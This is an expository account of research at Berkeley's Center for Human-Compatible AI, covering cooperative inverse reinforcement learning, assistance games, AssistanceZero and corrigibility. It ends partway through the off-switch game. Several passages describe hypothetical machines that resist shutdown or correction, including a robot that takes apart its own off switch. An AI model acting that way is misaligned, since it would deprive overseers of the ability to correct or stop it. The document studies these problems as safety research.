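# Research from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016 to 2019

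## How the center began and the ideas its papers rely on

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research center at the University of California, Berkeley, with branches at Cornell University and the University of Michigan. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, opened it in August 2016 and still directs it. Its researchers work mainly on value alignment, the problem of getting machines to pursue what people actually want. They assume that nobody can write down what people want completely and correctly. A machine should therefore treat human preferences as unknown and learn them, mostly from what people do.

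### Russell's worry about fixed objectives

According to *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, by AI Impacts, Russell saw the danger in combining the ability to make high-quality decisions with a goal that does not quite match human values. His concern had little to do with machines becoming conscious or malicious. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, described a system that optimizes over n variables but whose objective depends on only k of them. The system will push any of the other variables to an extreme if doing so improves its objective even slightly. If people care about that variable, the outcome may be terrible. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

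Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, gives a household example. A family tells its robot to cook a tasty, high-protein dinner but forgets to buy meat, and comes home to find that the robot has cooked the cat. The robot followed its instructions, which didn't account for the cat's sentimental value.

Russell argues that more capable machines make this worse, because a machine can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and controls more resources. This holds even if the machine has no survival instinct. As Russell (2017) put it in *Provably Beneficial AI*, the slides for a conference talk, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A machine with a slightly wrong objective therefore has an incentive to prevent people from correcting it.

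The same slides contain Russell's replies to skeptics. Some had compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answered that humanity was spending billions on the move to Mars with no plan for what to breathe there. He answered those who thought such machines would never exist with the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" on September 11, 1933, one day before Leo Szilard thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction. Russell relies too heavily on this story. It is a good reason to distrust confident denials from eminent people, but it doesn't show how likely this particular danger is. The argument about neglected variables is stronger because it applies to any powerful optimizer and doesn't depend on a forecast.

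### The launch and the 2016 grant

Russell had funding for work on value alignment before the center existed. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had recommended $342,727 for his project on the subject. The project's abstract, which Kumar reprints, outlined plans to develop a mathematical framework for alignment, test methods for aligning machines with people, and study how the human's loss depends on the machine's ability and on how far its values differ from the human's. In spring 2016, Russell taught a graduate course at Berkeley called "Human-Compatible AI." About 20 PhD students from several disciplines and 5 undergraduates took part, and they continued to meet weekly afterwards. By June, two months before the center opened, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had formulated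 value alignment as a game between a human and a robot.

A grant of $5,555,550 over five years from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, made the center possible. Open Philanthropy (2016), in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, explained that Russell would not have announced a center without substantial new funding, because he had already committed most of what he had. The grantmaker said it wanted to build a field, and it hoped that a well-funded center at a major university would attract new researchers and establish safety work within machine learning. When the center launched, Russell told Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, that the work was "in the very early stages." In the center's four-year review, *Progress Report*, Russell (2020) explained that its researchers had aimed most of their papers at the most selective mainstream conferences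 so that the ideas would reach beyond a small safety community.

Eight professors founded the center. Russell's co-founders at Berkeley were Pieter Abbeel, who works on robot learning; Anca Dragan, who works on interaction between people and robots; and Tom Griffiths, a professor of psychology and cognitive science who builds mathematical models of human thought. Griffiths was the only founder outside computer science. The two founders from Cornell were Bart Selman, known for automated reasoning, and Joseph Halpern, known for the logic of knowledge and uncertainty. The two from Michigan were Michael Wellman, who studies markets and games among software agents, and Satinder Singh Baveja, who specializes in reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to collect reward.

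Dragan's interest in the subject came from practice. She told Craig, Chari and colleagues (2017) in *Dynamical Systems* that robot designers always miss corner cases when they write an objective, and that as systems get better at optimizing, they commonly end up doing something nobody intended. She wanted robots that would not take the first objective they receive as "set in stone."

Open Philanthropy listed four topics that the center might take up:

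- value alignment through, for example, inverse reinforcement learning from several kinds of source, such as text and video;
- value functions that depend on terms such as "health" and "death," which a machine can observe only in part and people have defined only in part;
- the structure of human value systems, and what follows from people's inconsistency and limited powers of computation;
- conceptual questions, including the properties of an ideal value system, tradeoffs among people, and whether values stay stable over the long run.

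Only the first of these refers to a technique. The others read more like a program in philosophy or cognitive science and left the researchers much freedom in how to proceed.

The grantmaker also recorded a forecast, a 50% chance that in two years the center would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reputation in the field that at least one of the grantmaker's technical advisers considered reasonably good. The grant came to about $1.1 million a year, so the center would have to find nearly as much again elsewhere to reach $2 million. Russell thought a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and roughly $7 million a year later on.

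The forecast's outcome is only partly clear. In 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with a grant that now stands at $11,955,246 over five years, more than double the first. A funder does not usually do that for a center it thinks poorly of, so the part of the forecast about reputation probably came true, at least in Open Philanthropy's view. The renewal does not show what the center was spending in August 2018. Founders Pledge also credits the center's faculty with a very strong reputation in its charity recommendation, *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, but it drew on current and former Open Philanthropy staff, so its assessment is hardly independent.

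### Five concepts in one kitchen

The center's papers share a small technical vocabulary, and a robot that makes a woman's morning drink is enough to introduce all of it.

A *reward function* is a rule that gives each situation or action a number, and an agent tries to make the total as large as possible over time. The robot's reward function might give 10 points when the woman is holding a full cup and subtract 4 if the coffee grinder runs while she is asleep. Anything the rule leaves out counts for zero, which is why the cat was harmed.

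To turn such a rule into behavior, the robot needs a model of how its actions change the world. The usual one is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of a set of states (she is asleep or awake, the cup is empty or full), a set of actions (grind, pour, wait), the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward function. The word "Markov" marks a simplification: the next state depends only on the present state and action and not on anything earlier. Most versions add a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. The robot then looks for a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

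r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. If γ is 0.9 per minute, a cup worth 10 points that arrives in five minutes is worth about 5.9 points now.

An MDP assumes that the robot can see the state. If the bedroom door is shut, the robot can't see whether the woman is awake, and the problem becomes a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP. The robot acts on a probability distribution over the possible states and revises it as evidence comes in. Suppose it starts at 50% that she is awake. Then a floorboard creaks, which happens 80% of the time when she is awake and 10% of the time when she is asleep. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is awake rises to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05), or about 89%. Before the creak, the expected penalty for grinding was 2 points (half of 4). Afterwards it falls to about 0.4. If waiting until she appears loses 1 point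 because the coffee is late, the robot should wait before the creak and grind after it.

The same mathematics applies when the hidden thing is what the woman likes rather than something behind a door. A good deal of the center's research relies on this.

The center's papers rely on *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behavior that scores well. In IRL, as Russell defined it in a 2015 piece for the website Edge, a machine learns a reward function by observing how another agent behaves. A robot that watches a woman drink coffee for a few mornings should conclude that coffee matters to her, not that robots should drink it, and should then make coffee for her.

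Inferring a reward function from behavior is hard because many reward functions fit the same behavior. A function that gives zero to everything fits any behavior, since it makes every action equally good. The robot therefore needs some account of how wants lead to actions. Dragan explained the general method to Craig and colleagues. Working out how a person would act in a given state of mind is much easier than inferring her state of mind directly from an action, and Bayes' rule makes it possible to use the easier predictions to make the harder inference.

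The commonest such account at the center was the *noisily rational* human, also called the Boltzmann-rational human. This imaginary person chooses better options more often than worse ones, but not always. If option a has value Q(a) to her, she picks it with probability

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(a′)),

where the sum runs over all the options open to her and β measures how reliably she chooses. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes close to never making a mistake.

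Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the woman values coffee at 2 and tea at 1, or the other way round. With β = 1, a coffee lover takes coffee on about 73% of mornings. Over five mornings, the robot sees her take coffee four times and tea once. Each coffee multiplies the odds that she is a coffee lover by e (about 2.7), and the one tea divides them by e. The odds are now e³, or about 20 to 1, so the robot is about 95% sure that she prefers coffee. If it had assumed she was perfectly rational, the tea would have ruled out a coffee lover and the coffees would have ruled out a tea lover, so neither possibility would have fit what it saw.

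The formula includes noise for a good reason, but the noise accounts for only some kinds of mistake. The formula allows for slips and makes worse ones less likely. It does not account for a woman who pours decaf every day because someone mislabeled the jar, so the robot would conclude that she prefers decaf. Russell similarly pointed out in his grant proposal that our failure so far to cure cancer is no evidence that we don't care about curing it.

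### The standard model and the three principles

With these terms in place, the center's quarrel with the rest of AI is easy to state. Since its beginnings, according to Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, the field has worked within a "standard model" in which designers build systems to optimize a fixed, known objective. His favorite present-day case is the social media feed that maximizes users' "engagement." Russell held such feeds responsible for a drift toward extremes in public life, though he asserted the connection there without measuring it. The center offered a different model, with three principles:

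1. The machine's objective is to help people bring about the future they prefer.
2. The machine is explicitly uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. What people do gives the machine evidence about them.

The principles are about as old as the center. In his January 2017 slides, Russell called them "three simple ideas" and wrote of human "values" where he later wrote of preferences. "Preferences" is the more modest word, because a preference is about which outcome someone would choose, and a machine can serve it without a theory of whether the choice is good.

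The second principle has little effect without the third, as Russell pointed out in the same talk. Before the robot has seen any breakfasts, it assigns equal probability to coffee and tea, so either drink has an expected value of 1.5. If the robot can never learn more, it may as well average its two candidate reward functions and maximize the result, which returns it to the standard model with a fixed objective. If it can ask her, and asking reduces the reward by 0.1, it will serve the right drink for a reward of 2 and end up with 1.9. Uncertainty about the objective changes what the robot should do only when it can still get evidence about the objective, and that evidence comes from people. This is why the center's researchers expected machines of this kind to ask questions, act cautiously and accept correction. It also changes how to interpret people's orders. Russell told Kumar that what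 we ask for is evidence of what we want, "but it's not ground truth."

Russell planned to turn the principles into research by first defining a formal problem and assuming that the robot solves it arbitrarily well. The next steps were to prove that the human is better off with the robot than without it, and to move the theory "gradually towards reality." Such a proof can be no better than its description of the human, and Russell acknowledged that people are hard to describe because they are irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed and different from one another. He also proposed practical projects on personal assistants and smart homes, and simulated environments in which a robot could cause a disaster without hurting anyone.

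People often divide early AI safety researchers into theorists, who proved things about idealized agents, and empiricists, who ran experiments on systems that learn. Russell's center set out to do both theory and experiments. That may undercut the division, or the two kinds of work may have stayed separate within the same center.

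## 2016: Value alignment as a game between a human and a robot

The center's founding paper, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL), contains both theory and an experiment, though the theory has had more influence. In it, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled value alignment as a cooperative game between a human and a robot. The human knows what she wants but the robot doesn't, and both are rewarded only when she gets it. They called this a CIRL game, though later papers usually call it an assistance game. Much of the center's work grew out of this game, including the off-switch game, which is about when a machine should let a person turn it off.

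The paper begins with two faults in ordinary IRL. The first is that the robot may end up wanting coffee for itself, which can be fixed by making the woman's reward its only objective. The second, which is harder to fix, is that IRL assumes the woman gets her coffee as efficiently as she can while the robot watches. That is a poor way to teach. If she wanted the robot to take over the job, she would show it where she keeps the spare coffee and explain what to do when someone leaves the pot on the heating plate. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or make an undrinkable first cup under her guidance. In a CIRL game, both players can do such things without being separately instructed to teach or learn. She gains from teaching, and the robot from learning, because a better-informed robot will earn more reward for her.

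### The rules of the game

A CIRL game is an MDP with two players and a secret. It consists of:

- S, the set of world states, such as an empty or a full cup;
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot;
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters, one of which (θ) describes what this human wants;
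- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward, which is the same for both players;
- P₀(s₀, θ), the probability distribution that supplies the starting state and θ;
- γ, the discount factor.

At the start, only the human sees θ, but both players know the distribution it came from. At every step, both see the state, choose their actions and then see what the other did. The robot's policy may depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards, which could reveal θ. A *policy pair* consists of one policy for each player, and the best pair has the highest expected total of discounted reward.

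The shared reward distinguishes the game from the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer designs incentives for an employee who has his own desires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that a robot has no such desires, so misalignment in AI comes entirely from the robot's lack of information. If designers could state the right reward function, they could program it in. This assumption was natural for a robot that plans with an explicit reward function, but it is much less safe for a system whose goals, if it has any, come from training.

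A close predecessor of the game was the "hidden-goal MDP" of Fern and colleagues (2014), in which a machine also helps a person whose goal it cannot see. Their model treats the person as part of the environment, so she behaves in a fixed way and the machine adapts to her. In a CIRL game, she chooses her actions with the robot in mind, which allows her to teach it but also makes the game hard to solve.

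### Why the robot needs only a belief

A decentralized POMDP is a problem in which several players cooperate and each has information that the others lack. General algorithms for solving it take time that grows doubly exponentially, because each player may have to allow for everything the others could have seen so far.

Theorem 1 of the paper shows that CIRL games are easier to solve because each one can be reduced to a POMDP with a single decision maker. The POMDP has only |S| × |Θ| hidden states, and for every pair of policies in the game, it has a policy that achieves the same reward.

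The proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "grind if you want coffee, wait if you want tea," which she applies to her own θ. The coordinator doesn't know θ, so the problem is an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state is the pair (s, θ). In a general decentralized problem, the hidden state would also have to include each player's private history, which gets longer at every step. Here the only private information is θ, which never changes, so a kitchen with 1,000 states and a human with 10 possible tastes give 10,000 hidden states however long the game lasts.

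It follows that at least one optimal pair of policies depends on the past only through the current state and the robot's belief, which is its probability distribution over θ. Once the robot has updated its belief, it doesn't need to remember whether the woman took tea on Monday or Thursday. She can also work out the robot's belief, because she has seen everything it has seen.

Although the number of hidden states is manageable, there are too many rules. A rule assigns one of the human's actions to every possible θ, so there are |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ| rules. With four actions and ten tastes, the coordinator has to consider more than a million rules at each step. The center's researchers removed this computational burden two years later.

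### Paperclips and staples

A two-move example in the paper shows why teaching the robot can be useful. A paperclip is worth θ to a woman, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The woman moves first and can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot watches and then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

If she behaves as IRL assumes and makes what she likes best, she makes two staples whenever θ is below 0.5, two paperclips whenever it is above, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. A robot that sees two staples concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5. Since it will learn nothing more, it should act as if θ were the average of the remaining possibilities (the paper's Theorem 2), which is 0.25. On that estimate, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50 in total, so it makes 90 staples.

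Now let her true θ be 0.49, which means she likes staples very slightly better. If the robot interprets her choice in the way just described, the totals are:

| She makes | Worth to her | The robot makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

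The "expert" choice, two staples, leaves her about 4 points worse off overall. If she instead gives up 0.02 on her own move, she shows the robot that she is nearly indifferent, which is the most useful information for it.

The same comparison gives the range of θ in which she should do this. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ). One of each followed by 50 of each is worth θ + (1 − θ) + 50θ + 50(1 − θ), which is 51 whatever θ is. The mixed choice is at least as good when

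51 ≥ 92(1 − θ), or θ ≥ 41/92 ≈ 0.446.

Making one of each is at least as good for her as making two paperclips when 51 ≥ 92θ, or θ ≤ 51/92 ≈ 0.554. She should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, not just at 0.5. If the robot learns that she follows this new rule, it has no reason to change its own. When she makes two staples, it now infers an average θ of about 0.22, so it still makes 90 staples. When she makes one of each, it still infers an average of 0.5.

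Theorem 3 of the paper uses this example to prove only that expert demonstrations aren't always best, not that they are usually bad. The gain from teaching here is small. Averaged over all values of θ, it raises the total from 69 to about 69.3, because for most values the human has a clear preference and doesn't need to do anything special to convey it.

### Teaching on a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested a larger problem, using a grid whose squares carry different rewards. The reward of a square is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, and θ is the list of weights. Each feature measures how close the square is to a known point. In the first half of the game, the human steers while the robot learns. The robot then starts from a random square and steers itself.

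The robot ran a standard IRL method throughout and took the demonstrations at face value. The researchers compared two kinds of human. The expert collected as much reward as she could. The teacher chose the path τ that maximized

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

φ(τ) is the sum of the features along her path, and φ_θ is the sum the robot would expect from someone with weights θ. The first term is the reward she collects, the second is a penalty for misleading the robot, and η sets the balance between them. In the paper's illustration, the expert goes straight to the best square and stays there, so the robot learns little besides where that square is. The teacher visits both good areas, so the robot's estimate of the rewards is much closer to the truth.

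Over 500 randomly sampled sets of weights, the teacher did better on every measure. The robot lost less reward when it acted on its estimate, and the estimate was more accurate on two measures of distance. The F statistic, which compares the difference between conditions with the background variation, was above 962 for each measure. The differences are therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but the F statistic doesn't measure how large the benefit is.

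The experiment used programs in place of both humans, and the teaching program knew which learning method the robot was using. The paper predicts that experienced users of such systems will give demonstrations designed for fast learning. The experiment shows that they would benefit from doing so, but it doesn't test whether they will.

A follow-up varied how competent the robot expected the human to be. A robot that expects random behavior learns nothing from a demonstration. With a robot that expects perfection, the human can't signal which reward function is hers, because many of them lead to the same perfect path. The human did best with a robot that expected her to be good but fallible.

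### Nobody can agree in advance

In the paperclip game, the woman gets her 51 points because the robot interprets "one of each" as near-indifference and she knows it will. Theorem 1 assumes this kind of understanding, because the coordinator gives both players their policies before the human learns θ. But a person who buys a robot gets no such policy. This is the most serious objection to the CIRL game as a description of real assistance, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised it themselves. They wrote that computing the best policy pair is not the same as solving the game, and that programming both actors to follow a set policy is "clearly infeasible in reality." They left the coordination problem to future work.

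A year later, researchers at the center, among them the psychologist Griffiths, took it up in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017). The paper replaced the perfectly rational human with a noisily rational one and borrowed a model of how people teach each other. A teacher picks examples with the learner's beliefs in mind, and the learner interprets them knowing that she picked them for a reason. Taken literally, this leads to an endless regress of beliefs about beliefs. The model avoids the regress by looking for a fixed point, a way of choosing and a way of interpreting that fit each other. The human in this version teaches only because she prefers actions that lead to a good result for the team, and informative actions often do.

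They tested this on a simulated cooking task in which only the human knows the recipe. In one scenario, she wants soup, but the robot thinks she wants salad. At her second turn, she waits. A robot that expects her to teach it infers that she would have added spinach by now if she wanted salad, so it makes soup, while one that assumes she is ignoring it learns too little from her waiting. With four possible recipes and a fairly reliable human (β = 5), the pair cooked the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% for standard IRL. With a very erratic human (β = 1), the figures were 29% and 24%, so teaching helped little when her actions were mostly noise.

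The fixed point is not always unique. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a human can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing blue for blue is the natural convention, but pressing blue for red works equally well if both players follow it. People usually settle on the natural convention. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that the robot will do the same, so the coordination problem was reduced but not eliminated.

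### A cheaper solution and a first test with people

The cost of the rules went in 2018. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the basic step by which a planner works backward from the end of the game (the Bellman update). At each point in that calculation, the planner already has a candidate plan for the robot, including its response to every possible human action. The human knows θ, so the value of each of her actions under that plan follows directly:

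Q(s, aᴴ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) · V(s′, robot's plan after aᴴ),

where the sum runs over the possible next states. The planner takes her best action for each θ and discards every other rule. It never has to list the rules at all, and it loses no optimal solution.

The number of choices at each step falls from |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ| to |Aᴿ|. In a kitchen with two ingredients, each player has three actions, one for each ingredient and one for doing nothing. With six recipes, the old method has 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187 choices at each step and the new one has 3. When Malik and colleagues timed both methods with three recipes, the old update took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. The old update ran out of memory with four or more recipes, while the new one took about 0.3 seconds with six. To handle an imperfect human, the new method replaces her best action with probabilities that depend on the values of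 her actions. The noisily rational formula is one way to calculate these probabilities.

In larger games, the human taught the robot in stranger ways. In one, the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and the robot begins by preparing meat, which both need. She then prepares tomatoes if she wants soup, but does nothing for a turn if she wants a sandwich, because bread would fit either dish. A cook working alone would never waste the turn, but here the robot can infer from it that she wants a sandwich.

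Malik and colleagues also paired different humans with different robots, and the results suggest that success in this kitchen depended more on whether the human taught than on whether the robot expected teaching. When a simulated human taught, the pair succeeded more than 90% of the time on average across four kinds of robot. When she didn't, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and 41% if she was noisy. Changing the robot usually made far less difference. A robot that expected a rational teacher averaged 77%, and one that expected a rational human who ignored it averaged 76%.

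The same paper reports a pilot study of whether real people teach, with 12 participants, ten of whom had a technical background. Each cooked with two virtual robots, one using CIRL and one using IRL. Overall the CIRL robot did only marginally better (p = 0.08), but it was clearly ahead in the hardest version, with five recipes, and 10 of the 12 participants preferred it. The main text calls the study "very preliminary," which is more accurate than the appendix's claim of strong evidence. The experimenter had told the participants that one robot was a "student" who expected to be taught and the other an "observer" who did not. A new owner and her robot would have no such advance agreement, and the labels may also have influenced the ratings. The best sign that real people do teach is that many participants said they had behaved much the same with both robots. One said she picked ingredients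 to rule out wrong recipes as fast as she could.

### A human who is still learning what she wants

All this work assumed that the human knows θ, but often she doesn't. Someone arranging a new desk, for example, tries one layout and then another, and a robot that takes her first attempt as her settled preference will lock in a mistake.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this with a row of slot machines, or "arms," that pay out at different unknown rates. In each round the human proposes an arm, and the robot pulls that arm or a different one. The human sees the payout, but the robot sees only the human's proposals. The paper measures performance by *regret*, the reward lost by not pulling the best arm every time.

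They proved that the robot can help under fairly weak conditions. Suppose the human proposes the arm with the best record so far more often than any other. The robot can then usually pull the arm she has proposed most, while trying each of the others less and less often over time. This compensates for her failure to explore and for her mistakes, and the share of bad pulls falls to zero in the long run. The guarantee fails if the robot assumes that she already knows what she likes. If she is greedy and the robot always follows her most frequent proposal, the two can get stuck on a poor arm forever.

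Their strangest result is that a person who is worse at learning can be easier to help, if her behavior reveals more about what she has observed. Their example is a crude strategy, win-stay-lose-shift, in which the human proposes the same arm again if it just paid out and switches at random if it didn't. Without help, she keeps making mistakes, and her regret grows in proportion to time. But when payouts are 0 or 1, the robot can always tell from her proposal whether the last pull paid out. It therefore has all the information she has and can play as well as the best possible player. In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, the assisted human had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy.

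The result depends on letting the robot intercept her choices. When Chan and colleagues had the players take turns instead, win-stay-lose-shift lost much of its advantage, because each uninformed switch then used up a real pull. The simulations also showed that a robot with a wrong model of the human can do harm. One simulated learner, who usually chose the arm with the best record and occasionally a random one, gained about 2.1 points from a robot with the right model of her but lost almost 4 with a robot that assumed she already knew the best arm. The center also studied such modeling errors as a separate subject. Again, no real people took part, and Chan and colleagues called the use of simple strategies in their place a significant limitation.

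### AssistanceZero

For years the games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), including Russell and Dragan, raised the number to more than 10⁴⁰⁰. Their game takes place in a small version of Minecraft, the block-building video game. The human sees the plan of a house, but the assistant doesn't. Both players gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose a point for each mistake.

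A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, failed here. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues concluded that learning both to guess the human's plan and to act on that guess was too hard with the same noisy signal, so they separated the two tasks. Their program, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero's search requires the result of each move, but here the result depends on what the human does next and on a plan the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict both. The network estimates the probability of each type of block at every location, and the search uses these estimates to choose moves.

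The assistant also needed a model of the human to train with. The researchers recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions. Models that assumed people maximize reward predicted their moves badly and built too fast, while models that only imitated people built too slowly. A combination of imitation and search matched people most closely. With this simulated human, the assistant built 26% of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built about 3% and saved the human only four actions.

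They then tested the assistant with 16 people, which gives much better evidence than the 2018 pilot. Each participant built the same house five times. The first was for practice, and the other four were in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitation-trained assistant and with an expert human player. The researchers did not tell participants what kind of assistant they had. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it responded to corrections. After a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others of the same kind.

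AssistanceZero avoids the coordination problem by not seeking the best pair of policies. It fixes a model of the human and finds the best response, which turns the game into an ordinary POMDP for the assistant. This is in effect Fern's model, with the human as part of the environment. The human and the assistant don't have to agree on anything in advance, but the assistant is only as good as its model of people. The study suggests that a model based on a few recorded sessions was good enough for building small houses, where only the plan was in doubt.

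### New work in 2026

Two papers from July 2026 return to coordination. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), a Berkeley team that includes Russell, studied a human and an assistant who play the same short game repeatedly, while the human's preferences may change from round to round. The two start without a common language and have to develop one as they play. The team gives each player a learning algorithm and proves that their average reward will in time reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which few computer scientists expect to be true.

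The total shortfall from that 63% grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds, so halving the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the two share a codebook from the start, the total grows as the square root of T, and halving the average takes only four times as many. The two can thus coordinate without agreeing on policies. The assistant can use any of a broad class of algorithms, but the human has to compute a near-optimal joint plan from her past preferences and change it only rarely, which people don't do in everyday life. The guarantee also requires that earlier rounds not affect her preferences, though a helpful machine may well change what people want.

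In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) answer the puzzle of the two buttons. A human and a robot are finishing one of two block structures. Goal A needs two more blocks at the side. Goal B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The human wants A and puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes she is ignoring it would expect a person with goal A to do this always and a person with goal B to do it half the time. If the robot initially gave A a probability of b, Bayes' rule raises that to 2b/(1 + b). This is still under one half for any b below 1/3, so the robot finishes B. It would also have finished B if she had put the block on top, so she cannot get A, however rational the robot takes her to be.

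A robot does better if it expects the person to think about how it will respond. It reasons that someone who wanted B would have put the block on top to avoid confusion, so a block at the side must mean A. Several conventions are possible, but both players can separately work out how she would act if she ignored the robot, and this lets them settle on the same one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution whenever every goal has its own signal and signals carry no penalty. Buttons with equal penalties are harder, because a person ignoring the robot would have no reason to prefer either. The evidence is a proof and a simulated example, and the robot still depends on the human reasoning as modeled. Here, she can correct the robot only if it expects her to teach it, though that expectation made little difference in the 2018 kitchen.

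Other researchers have applied the game to language models. Laidlaw and colleagues had proposed treating chat messages as moves in the game, so that an assistant would gain from asking what the user means. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues in Singapore and Oxford built such an assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026). It lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. It then predicts the likely answers to a question and estimates how much they would improve its actions. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user. On household tasks it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many. When users could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards, it often didn't ask at all. Ordinary reasoning models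 asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned, whether or not a question would have helped. However, the "users" were also language models. Like AssistanceZero, the method plans using a fixed model of the human.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a rival approach, in which a coding assistant doesn't try to infer the programmer's goal. It learns to write the longest stretch of text that another model can predict, and leaves the real decisions to the programmer. That may be enough for boilerplate code, where one continuation is much likelier than the rest. It is less useful for a robot that has to choose between coffee and tea, because the right choice depends on what the woman wants.

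## 2016 to 2017: When a machine should let itself be switched off or overruled

In an assistance game, whatever the human does is evidence about what she wants, including reaching for the robot's off switch. The center's researchers saw this as an answer to the problem of Russell's coffee-fetching machine, which has a reason to resist shutdown. A robot that is unsure of its objective may do better by not disabling the switch, because her decision to use it is information about what she wants.

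### Corrigibility and indifference

In a 1951 radio talk, the computing pioneer Alan Turing imagined people controlling intelligent machines by "turning off the power at strategic moments." Nate Soares and colleagues, most of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, turned this into a formal problem in 2015. They called a machine *corrigible* if it lets people correct it. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates their five requirements. A corrigible machine

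- shuts down when someone presses the button;
- does not try to stop people from pressing it;
- does not try to press the button itself or cause others to press it;
- builds only machines that also obey shutdown commands;
- otherwise pursues its ordinary goal.

The leading idea at the time was *utility indifference*. Designers give the robot a compensating reward for shutting down, equal to what it expected to earn by carrying on. If it expects 8 points from making coffee, it gets 8 points when the woman turns it off. The robot then has no reason to guard the button, but also none to keep it working. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) showed that a simple version of this scheme fails easily. If the robot can earn a trivial extra reward by using the button's parts for something else, it will take the button apart. If the designers instead keep it exactly indifferent at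 every moment, nothing determines which action it chooses.

### Three moves and a switch

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for a reason why a robot would positively want the switch to work. Their game has one round. The robot is considering an action, such as brewing a pot of coffee, that is worth U to the woman. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first. It can act at once without giving her a say, for example by disabling the switch. It can propose the action and wait, in which case she either lets it go ahead or turns it off. Or it can switch itself off. Both players receive the same payoff:

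| Robot's move | If she chooses "off" | If she chooses "go ahead" |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let π(U) be the probability that she lets the robot go ahead when the action is worth U. According to the table, acting is worth E[U] on average, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth E[π(U)U]. The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the difference between waiting and the better of the two alternatives:

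Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}.

Comparing waiting with each alternative separately gives the same quantity in a more useful form:

Δ = min{E[−U(1 − π(U))], E[Uπ(U)]}.

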